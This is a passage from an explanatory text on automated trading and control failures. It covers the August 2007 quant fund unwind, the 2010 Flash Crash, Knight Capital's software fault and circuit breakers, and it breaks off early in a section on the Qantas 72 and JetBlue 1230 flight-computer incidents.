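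Khandani and Lo simulated a contrarian strategy, which buys yesterday's losers and shorts yesterday's winners in the expectation that prices have overshot and will partly come back. The position in each share is

position = −(share's return yesterday − average return yesterday) / number of shares

Suppose four shares returned +3, +1, −1 and −3 per cent yesterday, and the fund buys $100 million of shares and shorts another $100 million. It shorts $75 million of the first and $25 million of the second, and buys $25 million of the third and $75 million of the fourth. The simulation applied this rule every day to about 3,700 US shares.

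The rule is hand-written, with no numbers fitted to data. The real funds' models were closer to learned systems, because their managers looked for profitable patterns in past prices and company accounts.

The average gain was small and shrinking. Before trading costs, the simulated strategy made 1.38 per cent a day in 1995, 0.57 per cent in 1998 and 0.15 per cent in 2006. Khandani and Lo attribute the decline largely to competition. Funds made up for it by borrowing. If a fund has $100 million of shares on each side and makes $2 million, it earns 2 per cent if it put up $100 million of its own capital, but 8 per cent if it put up only $25 million and borrowed the rest. In the second case its leverage is 8 to 1, because it holds $200 million of positions on $25 million of capital. By 2006 the simulated strategy needed about that much leverage to earn what it had earned in 1998 at 2 to 1, the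 level that Khandani and Lo call unleveraged.

### The week of 6 August

Daily prices showed nothing wrong on Monday. The simulated strategy gained about 0.5 per cent that day, judging by its total for the week. It then lost money from Tuesday to Thursday and recovered most of the loss on Friday.

| Day | Return, unleveraged | Return at 8 to 1 | Left of $100 at 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% | $95.36 |
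| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% | $84.03 |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% | $72.60 |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% | $96.27 |

The last column adds up the daily returns, which assumes that the fund kept its positions at their original size. Such a fund would have lost over a quarter of its capital by Thursday evening but finished the week, including Monday, down only 1.72 per cent.

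The S&P 500 rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, so a person watching the main index would have seen no crisis. It fell 2.95 per cent on Thursday.

Real funds lost money on a similar scale. The Wall Street Journal reported that one Highbridge fund was down 18 per cent for the month by Wednesday, that a key Renaissance fund had lost 8.7 per cent, and that Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities fund lost more than 30 per cent in the week.

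### The unwind hypothesis

Khandani and Lo think the losses began when one large market-neutral fund, or a bank's own trading desk, quickly sold its holdings. Problems with US mortgages had caused heavy losses in July on loans and bonds that were hard to sell. An institution that needed to raise cash, or wanted to reduce its risk, could do so faster by closing its share positions than by selling those loans and bonds.

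To close its positions, a fund had to sell the shares it had bought and buy back the ones it had shorted. The shares it sold fell, and the shares it bought back rose. This hardly moved the market as a whole, because the sales and purchases were about equal, but it hurt every fund with similar positions. Many funds had similar positions because their managers had searched the same historical data for profitable patterns, and many used the same commercial software to measure risk.

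Because these funds were leveraged, their losses then led to more selling. A fund that started Tuesday with $100 million of capital and $800 million of positions had $72.6 million of capital by Thursday evening. If it still held all its positions, its leverage had risen to 11 to 1. To get back to 8 to 1, it had to close about 27 per cent of them, using the same kind of trades that had caused its losses. Some funds did this because their lenders or their own risk limits required it, and others probably chose to. Their trades pushed prices further against everyone else who held those shares.

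By Thursday the selling had probably spread to ordinary funds that only buy shares, which may partly explain the fall in the S&P 500. Newspapers blamed that day's news, including a French bank's decision to stop withdrawals from three mortgage-related funds.

Friday's rebound is the best evidence for the hypothesis. If the patterns behind the strategy had permanently stopped working, it would be hard to explain why prices returned so quickly. The losses were also largest among medium-sized companies, where one would expect such funds to concentrate, because the largest companies' shares offered them little profit and the smallest companies' were too hard to trade in bulk.

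Khandani and Lo (2008), in a follow-up also called *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, used records of individual trades to refine the timing. They found signs of a 45-minute burst of selling on 1 August and a longer one on Monday 6 August, from the opening until about 1 p.m., neither of which was visible in the daily prices. They also ranked shares by five common measures, such as book value relative to share price. In early August these rankings explained more than 10 per cent of the differences in trading volume between shares, compared with less than 5 per cent before July, as one would expect if funds that used such measures were closing their positions together.

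This evidence is indirect. The share prices and trades are real, but the strategy's returns are simulated and ignore trading costs, and the 8 to 1 leverage is an estimate. Nobody has publicly identified the first seller. Khandani and Lo say they can't tell whether it was forced to sell, and that several managers may instead have separately decided to reduce risk without realising how many others held the same shares.

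*Statistically validated network of portfolio overlaps and systemic risk* (2016) found in holdings data that hedge funds bought unusually similar sets of shares in the quarter that included August 2007. But the data don't show the selling itself, because the funds reported their holdings almost two months after the event.

### Why no fund's own data gave a warning

The contrarian rule works when shares that fell sharply yesterday tend to recover today. During the unwind, a share that fell on Tuesday was likely to fall again on Wednesday, because the funds selling it hadn't finished. The right response to the same input was now to sell instead of buy, which makes this a relation shift. It was also an endogenous shift, since the selling came from funds that used similar models. The rule made matters worse for its user by treating shares that had fallen further as better bargains, so large losses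 tended to lead to larger bets the next day.

This could happen even if the models contained no mistakes. Khandani and Lo imagine a popular strategy of buying all shares with odd identification numbers and shorting those with even ones. The numbers have nothing to do with a company's prospects, but if one large fund closed such a portfolio quickly, every other fund using the strategy would lose money.

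A fund's own records contained past prices and the effects of its own trades, but not other funds' positions or the effect on prices if all those funds sold at once. Testing the strategy on an earlier crisis would not have helped either. In August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management suffered ruinous losses, the simulated contrarian strategy showed no sign of stress. At the time, fewer funds traded both bonds and shares, and the strategy probably had less money and less leverage behind it.

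The funds' successful trading also made past data understate future risk. They bought shares that had fallen and sold shares that had risen, which dampened price movements. The low recorded volatility then seemed to justify more borrowing.

A manager could still have noticed that profits were shrinking, which suggested competition. Someone with access to an industry database could also have seen that funds in the two relevant categories managed over $160 billion at the start of 2007. These were reasons to suspect crowding, meaning that too many investors held the same positions for all of them to sell at once, but they did not indicate when the selling would start.

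### Twenty-five standard deviations

Goldman's finance chief, David Viniar, told the Financial Times that the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". A standard deviation measures the typical distance of a day's return from the average. If returns follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the probability of a loss at least k standard deviations from the average is approximately

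p ≈ e^(−k²/2) / (k√(2π))

For k = 25, the top of the fraction is e^(−312.5), or about 1.9 × 10⁻¹³⁶, and the bottom is about 62.7, so p is about 3.1 × 10⁻¹³⁸. With 250 trading days a year, one such day should come once in 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years, whereas the universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) gives the same waiting time.

Goldman might conceivably have been that unlucky. But suppose that someone starts out a trillion times more confident in the normal distribution than in a "fat-tailed" alternative, which gives extreme days more weight. Nassim Taleb uses one such alternative in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), a Student t distribution with a tail exponent of 2. Under it, a loss 25 times the scale of the distribution has a probability of about 1 in 1,250. Seeing one such day multiplies the odds in favour of the normal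 distribution by

(3.1 × 10⁻¹³⁸) / (8.0 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹³⁵

The trillion-to-one odds in favour become odds of more than 10¹²² to one against. The sensible conclusion is that the model was wrong.

The estimated probability of the event depends heavily on the assumed distribution. Under Taleb's alternative, the event happens about once in five years, although daily share returns probably have thinner tails than that. Dowd and colleagues call fat tails irrelevant because the event would still be practically impossible if its probability were 10¹⁰⁰ times higher, but this doesn't follow, because Taleb's alternative raises the probability by far more.

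Khandani and Lo suggest another possibility, that the standard deviation itself sometimes jumps. This fits the unwind well. If crowded selling made returns ten times as variable as usual, a loss of 25 ordinary standard deviations would be only 2.5 standard deviations at the new level, which happens about one day in 160. Viniar's figure also depended on Goldman's own model. In the simulated strategy, Wednesday's and Thursday's losses were each about 5.5 standard deviations, measured by the variability of its returns in 2006. Under a normal distribution, even a loss of that size should happen only about once in 200,000 years.

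In January 2015, years after the crisis, Viniar's successor Harvey Schwartz similarly described a sudden move in the Swiss franc as "something like a 20-plus standard deviation move", according to Business Standard's *Fat-tailed statements*.

### What people did with the time they had

In some market crashes, programs trade faster than people can react, but in August 2007 managers had three evenings to study their losses and the authority to override their models. By the definition used earlier, the funds had a human in the loop. The simulated returns at 8 to 1 leverage show how various decisions would have turned out.

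| Decision | Result, Tuesday to Friday |
|---|---|
| Keep the original positions | −3.7% |
| Close everything on Tuesday evening | −4.6% |
| Cut positions each evening to restore 8 to 1 | −7.4% |
| Halve positions on Wednesday evening | −9.9% |
| Close everything on Wednesday evening | −16.0% |
| Close everything on Thursday evening | −27.4% |

These figures are calculated as if a fund could close its positions at the day's final prices, but a fund selling in a hurry would probably have got worse prices. Managers who waited until the losses were undeniable before acting had the worst results.

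Khandani and Lo report that many of the affected funds cut their positions and missed part of the rebound. Investors who reduced risk during the month lost the most, while many who kept their positions made money for August as a whole. An index of market-neutral share funds lost only 0.39 per cent for the month.

Some of the traders who normally steadied prices also seem to have withdrawn. Several hedge funds had been acting as informal market-makers, buying from hurried sellers and selling to hurried buyers for a small profit. Unlike official market-makers, they had no duty to keep trading. Falling profits and larger price movements suggest that they began to withdraw on 8 August, according to the follow-up study. A trader who instead opened contrarian positions based on that day's prices and held them for five days would have earned 8.2 per cent without extra leverage.

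Goldman, too, put money in, but only after the rebound. On Monday 13 August it announced that it and outside investors were adding $3 billion to Global Equity Opportunities, then worth $3.6 billion, according to Euromoney's *Monday August 13*.

Selling was a reasonable choice for each manager. On Thursday evening nobody knew that Friday would bring a rebound, and another day like Thursday would have left a fund leveraged 8 to 1 with about 61 per cent of its starting capital. But the combined selling deepened the losses, and Khandani and Lo describe cutting risk as both prudent and disastrous. A lender could also force a manager to sell. Managers did not know what positions other funds held, and they would not have learned this in a few more days.

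Agreeing in advance to borrow less might have helped, but Khandani and Lo doubt that such an agreement could last. Each fund would gain by borrowing more while its rivals held back.

### Crowding since 2007

Using different models does not solve the problem if they lead to the same trades. *Penalize the Common Trade* (2026) describes two funds whose models have different designs but use similar prices and company filings. Both may buy the same shares after good news and sell them after losses. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) reports a simulation of AI financial advisers in which shared risk rules contributed more to market-wide selling than shared opinions about individual shares did.

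The closest recent parallel is the summer of 2025. Quantitative share funds lost 4.2 per cent from June to late July, according to a Goldman estimate cited in MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025's Quant Fund Wobble*. MSCI, which sells risk models to investors, found unusual correlations between common share-picking factors and considered the unwinding of crowded positions a plausible cause. Funds recovered about 30 per cent of July's losses in the last week of that month, according to Morgan Stanley figures in Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds pare back July losses after challenging summer* (2025). As in 2007, a rebound followed a run of losses, but the 2025 episode lasted weeks and did far less damage.

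In 2026 the crowding centred on shares linked to artificial intelligence. Mackenzie and Cooper report in *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August* that quantitative funds' average gain for the year fell from 14.4 per cent on 22 June to 10.8 per cent in early July. Many managers again responded by cutting leverage and risk, according to Hedgeweek's *Crowded AI trades hit hedge funds as quant and stockpickers cut risk*.

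Crowding also affects funds run by people. *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026) describes a sell-off in October that hit human stock-pickers at least as hard as algorithmic funds. It cites Goldman data on stock-pickers, quantitative funds and funds that combine several strategies. From the Covid pandemic to the end of 2025, all three groups never lost more than 0.8 per cent on the same day. In 2026 this had happened three times by mid-October. These episodes resemble August 2007 less closely, because the wider market was also moving sharply. South Korea's main share index fell more than 7 per cent on 15 October, one of the three days.

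## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The steepest part of the US market crash of 6 May 2010, known as the Flash Crash, lasted about four and a half minutes, whereas the fund managers of August 2007 had three evenings to think. Between 2:41 and 2:45:28 p.m. New York time, the main share indexes fell by 5 to 6 per cent, to lows 9 to 10 per cent below their opening levels. By about 3 p.m. they had made up most of the fall. No news explained the fall or the recovery. Most accounts place the start of the crash in the market for one futures contract.

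The selling program at the centre of the official account followed a fixed rule written by engineers. The high-frequency traders on the other side keep their programs secret, so outsiders can't tell how far those programs were fitted to data.

### The contract and the order book

An E-mini is a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500 index, so when the index is at 1,100, one contract is worth $55,000. An investor who owns shares and fears a fall can sell E-minis, so that if prices do fall, the gain on the futures offsets the loss on the shares. The contract trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, and its price usually moves slightly before share prices do.

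The exchange's computer keeps an order book, a list of traders' offers to buy or sell, with the price and number of contracts for each. Suppose the best offers to buy are for 500 contracts each at 1,100.00, 1,099.75 and 1,099.50. Selling 1,200 contracts at whatever price is available uses up the offers at the top two prices and part of those at the third, and the price drops by half a point. If there were offers for only 50 contracts at each price, the same sale would push the price down by almost six points. A market is liquid when traders can buy or sell a lot without moving the price much.

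High-frequency traders post many of these standing offers, but they hold contracts only briefly. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found that about 15 such accounts, out of more than 15,000 in the E-mini market, did a third of the trading in the three days before the crash.

### From 2:32 to 3:08

The staffs of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of share markets, published the official account on 30 September 2010 as part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

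On 6 May, investors feared that a European government would default on its debts, and by 2:30 p.m. the Dow was down about 2.5 per cent. Standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from about $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion, according to *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a summary of the findings in the trade publication FOW.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. The regulators did not name the company, but the press identified it as Waddell & Reed. Its program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the order was filled.

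High-frequency traders, long-term investors and arbitrageurs bought the first contracts. The arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought E-minis and sold either shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. Their trades spread the selling from Chicago to the share market.

| New York time | What happened in the E-mini market |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
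| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them. The price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, many of them with one another, but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of offers to buy remain, less than 1% of the morning's level. The exchange's computer pauses trading |
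| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies, then rises |
| 2:51 | The program stops selling |
| 3:08 | The price is nearly back to where it was before the fall |

The five-second pause came from a safeguard called Stop Logic. Many traders leave stop orders with the exchange, instructing it to sell if the price falls to a chosen level. One sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. The exchange's computer halts trading when a chain of these orders would move the E-mini by more than six points. During the pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place. An auction then sets the price at which trading restarts.

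### Volume without buyers

Large investors often sell at a fixed share of trading volume because a busy market can usually absorb more than a quiet one. Selling this way assumes that high volume means many willing buyers.

On the three previous days, about 5,900 E-minis traded in an average minute. At that pace, 9 per cent of volume is about 530 contracts a minute, and the program would have needed about two hours and 20 minutes to sell the 75,000 contracts it sold in 19 minutes on 6 May. The same company had made a sale at least as large within the previous twelve months, but it had used both traders and programs and spread the sale over five hours.

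The rule is dangerous because trading volume can rise without any more investors wanting to own E-minis. For example, if 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then buy and resell the same contracts until volume reaches 100,000, the program sells 9,000.

The program's own sales can produce that rise. Let B be the volume that has nothing to do with the program, and let n be the number of times each contract it sells changes hands within the minute, counting its own sale. Then

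sales next minute = 0.09 × (B + n × sales this minute)

With B at 10,000 and no resale (n = 1), sales settle at about 990 contracts a minute. If each contract changes hands five times, they settle at about 1,640. If each changes hands ten times, sales climb from 900 to 1,710 to 2,439 and eventually level off at 9,000, as in the example above. If n exceeds 1/0.09, or about 11, the program keeps selling faster until it runs out of contracts.

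These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has published how often each contract changed hands. But the staffs of the two agencies described the same mechanism. They found that the program sold faster as volume rose, even though investors and arbitrageurs had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales. They also warned that high volume is not a reliable sign of liquidity in a volatile market.

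This was a relation shift, because a volume figure that justified faster selling on an ordinary day was now a reason to sell more slowly or not at all. It was also an endogenous shift, because trading programs had produced the extra volume. A much cruder rule, such as a cap of 1,000 contracts a minute, would have avoided the problem, because the sale would have taken at least 75 minutes however often other traders resold the contracts.

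### Rules that stayed the same

Kirilenko and colleagues had the records to investigate why the fast traders resold so much. The exchange gave the CFTC data on every trade in the main E-mini contract from 3 to 6 May, including codes for the buyer's and seller's accounts and the time to the nearest second.

They first identified the intermediaries, the accounts that make markets. An account qualified if it traded at least ten contracts on one of the three days before the crash and kept its holdings within two limits. Its end-of-day position could average no more than 5 per cent of its daily volume, and its minute-by-minute holdings could typically differ from that position by no more than 0.5 per cent of that volume. They labelled the 16 most active of these accounts High Frequency Traders and the rest, about 190 on an average day, Market Makers. Because the sorting used only the days before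 the crash, an account's behaviour during the crash could not affect its label.

The High Frequency Traders and Market Makers took on little risk. The High Frequency Traders as a group never held more than about 4,000 contracts, or the Market Makers more than 1,500, and together they stayed below 6,000 on all four days. The program had 75,000 to sell. Between 2:32 and 2:45, long-term sellers sold about 80,000 contracts net, while long-term buyers bought only about 50,000. The gap of 30,000 was five times what the intermediaries were willing to hold, and arbitrageurs and other opportunistic traders took most of it.

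Kirilenko and colleagues compared each group's second-by-second changes in holdings with the price changes in the same second and the previous 20 seconds. On the ordinary days, High Frequency Traders bought as the price rose and sold as it fell, while Market Makers did the opposite within the same second. As the price fell on 6 May, the Market Makers' pattern changed significantly. The High Frequency Traders' pattern did not change significantly when all the terms were tested together, and only one term showed a change on its own, about what chance would produce.

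The simplest reading of that result is that the fast programs followed their usual rules while the rest of the market changed. The result doesn't prove this, because the records include completed trades but not the offers that traders posted and withdrew. A program could have changed its offers without the study detecting it.

Rules like these can become harmful when the market changes, even if the rules stay the same. Suppose that 16 fast traders will each hold at most 250 contracts, or 4,000 in all. While sellers bring 900 contracts a minute and investors buy 900, the fast traders pass everything on and the price barely moves. If investors buy only 500 a minute, the fast traders accumulate 400 a minute and reach their limits in ten minutes. After that, a trader who buys another contract has to sell one, but the other 15 are also at their limits, so they can only pass contracts around at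 falling prices. In the actual crash, during the last 15 seconds before trading paused, high-frequency traders traded about 135 contracts for every one they kept.

The fast traders were also unusually good at selling just before the price fell. On the ordinary days, High Frequency Traders made about 34 per cent of all sales that accepted a standing offer to buy. Their share rose to 55 per cent in the last 100 contracts before the price dropped a level, and the pattern on 6 May was similar. This costs slower traders a fraction of a point when the order book is full. When the book was nearly empty, taking the last offers to buy at each price probably helped to push the market down, although Kirilenko and colleagues do not claim that their figures show cause and effect.

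A firm that tested its program on 3, 4 and 5 May would have found nothing wrong with it. The limit on holdings is a sensible way to protect the firm by passing risk to someone else, but on 6 May too few people were willing to take that risk.

### Shares for a cent

The E-mini had begun to recover when the trouble in individual shares became severe. Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and was back at $39.51 by 2:50. Apple shares briefly traded for almost $100,000 each.

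These prices came from stub quotes, which are offers that market makers post without expecting anyone to accept them. Market makers in shares had to keep some offer posted at all times, and a firm that didn't want to trade could comply by offering to buy at a cent or sell at $100,000. Many small investors had left instructions to sell at any price once a share fell far enough. When the real offers disappeared, the exchanges' computers matched some of these orders with the stub quotes.

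The real offers disappeared partly because many firms had set their trading systems to shut down automatically after extreme price moves, so that a person could decide what to do. Those people told regulators they had considered that the prices might be errors, that the exchanges might later cancel some trades and leave the firm holding the other half of a deal, and that, since everything was falling at once, something terrible might have happened that they hadn't heard about yet. Some firms widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, others went back to trading by hand in a few shares, and some stopped trading altogether.

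Shutting down its trading system and asking a person what to do is about the safest fallback for a single firm, but when many firms do this within the same few minutes, they remove the buyers that everyone else's systems depend on.

Extreme prices affected only a small part of trading. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 98 per cent of the roughly two billion shares traded changed hands within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price. The exchanges cancelled over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 shares and funds, at prices more than 60 per cent away from that level. Less extreme trades stood, so investors who had sold at half price got nothing back.

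### The dispute over the cause

Newspapers reported the regulators' findings as a story about one clumsy sale. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, disputed that account on 1 October 2010. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010) wrote that there was "no one culprit" and pointed to the bad news from Europe and the shortage of buyers by mid-afternoon. A few weeks later he told aiCIO, a magazine for investment managers, that the sale was just one domino, but the first to fall.

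Nanex, Eric Hunsader's market research firm, objected after Waddell & Reed gave it the records of the sale. Nanex found that the program had sold most of its contracts after the low point, as prices were recovering, and that it had stopped when prices fell sharply. Nanex blamed the firms that had bought the contracts and then sold 2,000 or more of them at a time, as fast as they could. Flood added in *Flash Crash Report Points Finger at Wrong Source of Big Trade* that the program belonged to Waddell & Reed's broker, Barclays Capital, and that people close to the trade said the program had handled much larger orders without trouble. The CFTC replied that its staff stood by their description of the program and had interviewed the seller and the broker.

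The disagreement over timing is smaller than it sounds. By the regulators' count, the program sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and the other 40,000 afterwards. Investors' sales exceeded their purchases by 30,000 contracts before the pause, so without the program's first 35,000 sales, and if everyone else had acted the same, investors would have bought slightly more than they sold. Whether the program took account of price is harder to settle, because nobody has published its code.

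Other parts of Nanex's case are weaker. It maintained that the seller never sent orders for immediate execution, but Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen obtained the seller's trading data and found that half its orders were of this kind. Nanex also suspected "quote stuffing", in which a firm floods the exchanges with orders to slow everyone else down. Executives of the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq rejected this, according to Financial Planning's *Data Firm Blames High-Frequency Traders for Flash Crash*. Nanex thought that a large futures sale and a large sale of funds 25 milliseconds apart looked coordinated, but the executives said the delay was the time one market took to respond to the other.

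Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash*, proposed a different weak point, the arbitrage that links markets. Arbitrage lets a seller in Chicago reach buyers in New York, because arbitrageurs buy the futures and sell shares. Just before the crash, prices in the different markets stopped matching, and the shares affected first were the first to crash. Yueshen explains in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that the seller made most of its sales after this breakdown, when it could reach only the buyers in its own market. When the gap was widest, E-minis were on sale for over 1 per cent less than buyers were offering for SPY. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that the breakdown cost the seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or 2 to 6 per cent of the value of the sale, which makes the seller a victim of the crash as well as a possible cause. They call their evidence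 suggestive, and it doesn't explain what broke the link.

In April 2015 the US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his bedroom in his parents' house in London. Sarao was spoofing, which means placing orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them, to mislead other traders about supply and demand. According to the CFTC (2015), he had modified an ordinary trading program to place four to six very large sell orders at once and keep them at least three or four price levels away from the best offer.

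Sarao later admitted doing this on the day of the crash. His program ran for over four hours and changed its orders more than 81,000 times, but other traders accepted only 81 contracts. The orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of all offers to sell in the order book, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). He cancelled them at 2:40, a minute or two before the steepest fall. The court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. In 2020, after he had helped the government with other cases, a judge sentenced him to a year's home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

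Sarao's admission covers the spoofing and its contribution to a lopsided order book, but it doesn't establish that the crash would not have happened without him. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper titled *The Flash Crash*, think it probably would have. They used the complete order book, recorded to the millisecond, to test whether, on several days, a surplus of sell orders far from the current price, where Sarao had placed his, predicted a fall. They found little or no relation, and any effect was minuscule. But they concede that nobody can now rule out that some programs used those distant orders as a signal.

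Aldrich and colleagues found the regulators' explanation consistent with their data. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* also supports it, arguing that sales of this size can cause such crashes even though they are small relative to a day's trading. The large sale therefore remains the best-supported trigger, but it was not enough by itself to cause the crash, which also depended on a market that was already short of buyers and in which many traders would hold only very small positions.

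Reports of SPY trades also began to arrive late just as the crash started. The delay reached 90 seconds, and prices recovered soon after the system began to label the late reports. Traders who noticed that their prices were out of date had good reason to stop trading, so the delay could have been a cause of the crash. It could equally have been a result of very heavy trading. Aldrich and colleagues called their observations preliminary.

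### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a software fault cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The market had no shortage of buyers that morning, and the customer orders that triggered the fault were small and ordinary.

Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. The router still contained an old function that nobody was supposed to use. In late July, Knight incorrectly installed new code for a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. According to the SEC, orders for the scheme then triggered the old function, where a defect stopped the router from detecting when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more.

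Knight's router made over four million trades, about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 small customer orders, the SEC found in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies that it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold short $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. Closing these positions produced the loss, which took the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

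Knight's failure lasted forty-five minutes, a long time compared with the Flash Crash. The router kept trading while Knight's staff looked for the fault, at an eventual cost of about $10 million a minute. Knight had a tool for monitoring its risk, but Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a legal summary, explains that the firm had not connected it to the system that sent orders, so exceeding a limit did not stop the orders.

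A position limit that automatically stopped all orders at $500 million would have prevented most of the loss, whether the cause was bad code, false news or a market without buyers. If Knight's unwanted positions built up steadily, they passed that level in under four minutes. The SEC already required firms with direct access to the exchanges to have controls against such errors, and it fined Knight $12 million for breaking that rule.

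### Circuit breakers since 2010

In May 2010 the US had market-wide circuit breakers, but the fall did not trigger them. Individual stocks such as Accenture had no comparable protection.

The exchanges introduced single-share circuit breakers on 10 June 2010, starting with the companies in the S&P 500. If a share's price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes. The weakness of these breakers was that they responded only after a trade at an absurd price had happened.

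In 2012 the SEC approved a replacement called limit up–limit down, which sets a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes and blocks trades outside it. With a 5 per cent band and an average price of $40, nobody can sell below $38, so an order to sell at any price waits instead of matching a one-cent bid. If trading can't return inside the band within 15 seconds, it pauses for five minutes. Regulators also banned stub quotes and clarified which trades the exchanges would cancel, because uncertainty about this had led some firms to stop trading on 6 May.

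The bands were severely tested on 24 August 2015, when share prices opened sharply lower after falls around the world. The breakers paused trading 1,278 times that day. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of these pauses were in 327 exchange-traded products, most of which are funds that hold a basket of shares and themselves trade like a share. The affected products averaged more than three pauses each, so trading often resumed only to stop again. Four-fifths of all exchange-traded products had no pauses.

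The price of such a fund normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds because arbitrageurs buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning, other safeguards against a sudden collapse delayed the start of trading on the New York Stock Exchange for nearly half the shares the funds held. Arbitrageurs then had no reliable prices for comparison, and some funds fell far below the value of their holdings. Mary Jo White, then chair of the SEC, described these as sharp discounts, according to Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*.

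So protections that made sense for individual shares seem to have weakened the link that kept the funds' prices sensible. That can't be the whole explanation, because a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index also swung wildly, although every Nasdaq-listed share had opened on time. The SEC's analysis cited several other causes, including orders to sell at any price, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*. The analysis also criticised the exchanges' lack of a uniform approach, according to the National Law Review's *Research Note* (2016).

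Before the pandemic, market-wide circuit breakers had halted trading on only one day, 27 October 1997. Under rules in force since 2013, all US share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below its previous close. This happened on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and had calmed the market. But on three of the four days the index still closed below the level that had triggered the halt, and on 16 March it finished 12 per cent down.

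Investors sold in March 2020 because they had good reason to think shares were worth less, and a pause in trading could not change that. In the 2010 Flash Crash, prices had fallen far below what investors thought shares were worth, and buyers returned after a five-second pause, though the pause may not have been what brought them back.

A circuit breaker also has to suit the way prices fall, and the Chicago exchange's controls did not suit the fall that followed the false tweet of April 2013. Circuit breakers are software and can themselves malfunction. On 3 June 2024, a technical problem with the published price bands halted trading in dozens of shares even though there was no crash. During the same episode, some Berkshire Hathaway shares, worth more than $600,000 each, traded at $185.10, and the New York Stock Exchange later cancelled the trades.

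## Flight computers that acted on false data: Qantas 72 and JetBlue 1230

When a flight computer acts on false data, the aircraft moves before anyone can intervene, and the movement can't be cancelled afterwards the way a stock exchange can cancel trades at absurd prices. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, twice pitched nose-down without a command from its pilots. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured. On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an Airbus A320, pitched down less violently. Within a month, Airbus had asked airlines to modify about 6,000 aircraft.

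The flight computers in both aircraft count as hand-written systems because engineers set their rules rather than fitting them to data. On the A330 used for Flight 72, software tools automatically turned much of the engineers' specification into code. The software worked as specified on that flight, but a design assumption about the false data it might receive was wrong. The cause of the JetBlue incident is less certain.

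### Fly-by-wire and angle of attack

In a conventional airliner, mechanical parts carry the pilots' movements to the hydraulics that move the control surfaces. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's sidestick sends electrical signals to computers, which calculate how far each surface should move and send commands to the hydraulics. The most important surfaces here are the elevators, hinged panels on the tail that push the nose up or down.

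The computers can also move the elevators without a pilot's command, for example to prevent a stall. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. This angle, called the angle of attack, can be high even when the aircraft's nose is level with the horizon, because the air meets the wing from below if the aircraft is sinking. An A330 normally cruises at an angle of attack of 2 or 3 degrees. If the angle passes a set limit, the computers push the nose down, and the pilots can't overrule them by pulling back on the stick.

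A false reading can therefore put an aircraft into a dive. To guard against this, the A330 carries three air-data units. Each has its own angle-of-attack sensor, a vane on the outside of the fuselage that lines up with the airflow. With only two units, the computers could detect a disagreement but not which unit was wrong. With three, they can go by the majority.

The simplest way to do that is to use the middle value. If the units report 2.2, 2.3 and 50 degrees, the middle value is 2.3, and a single faulty unit cannot push the result outside the range of the other two. The A330's computers handled most measurements this way. But one angle-of-attack vane was on the left of the fuselage and two were close together on the right. When the aircraft slipped sideways, both right-hand vanes could be wrong at once, which would make the middle value wrong too. The engineers therefore wrote a special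 rule for angle of attack.

### The 1.2-second rule

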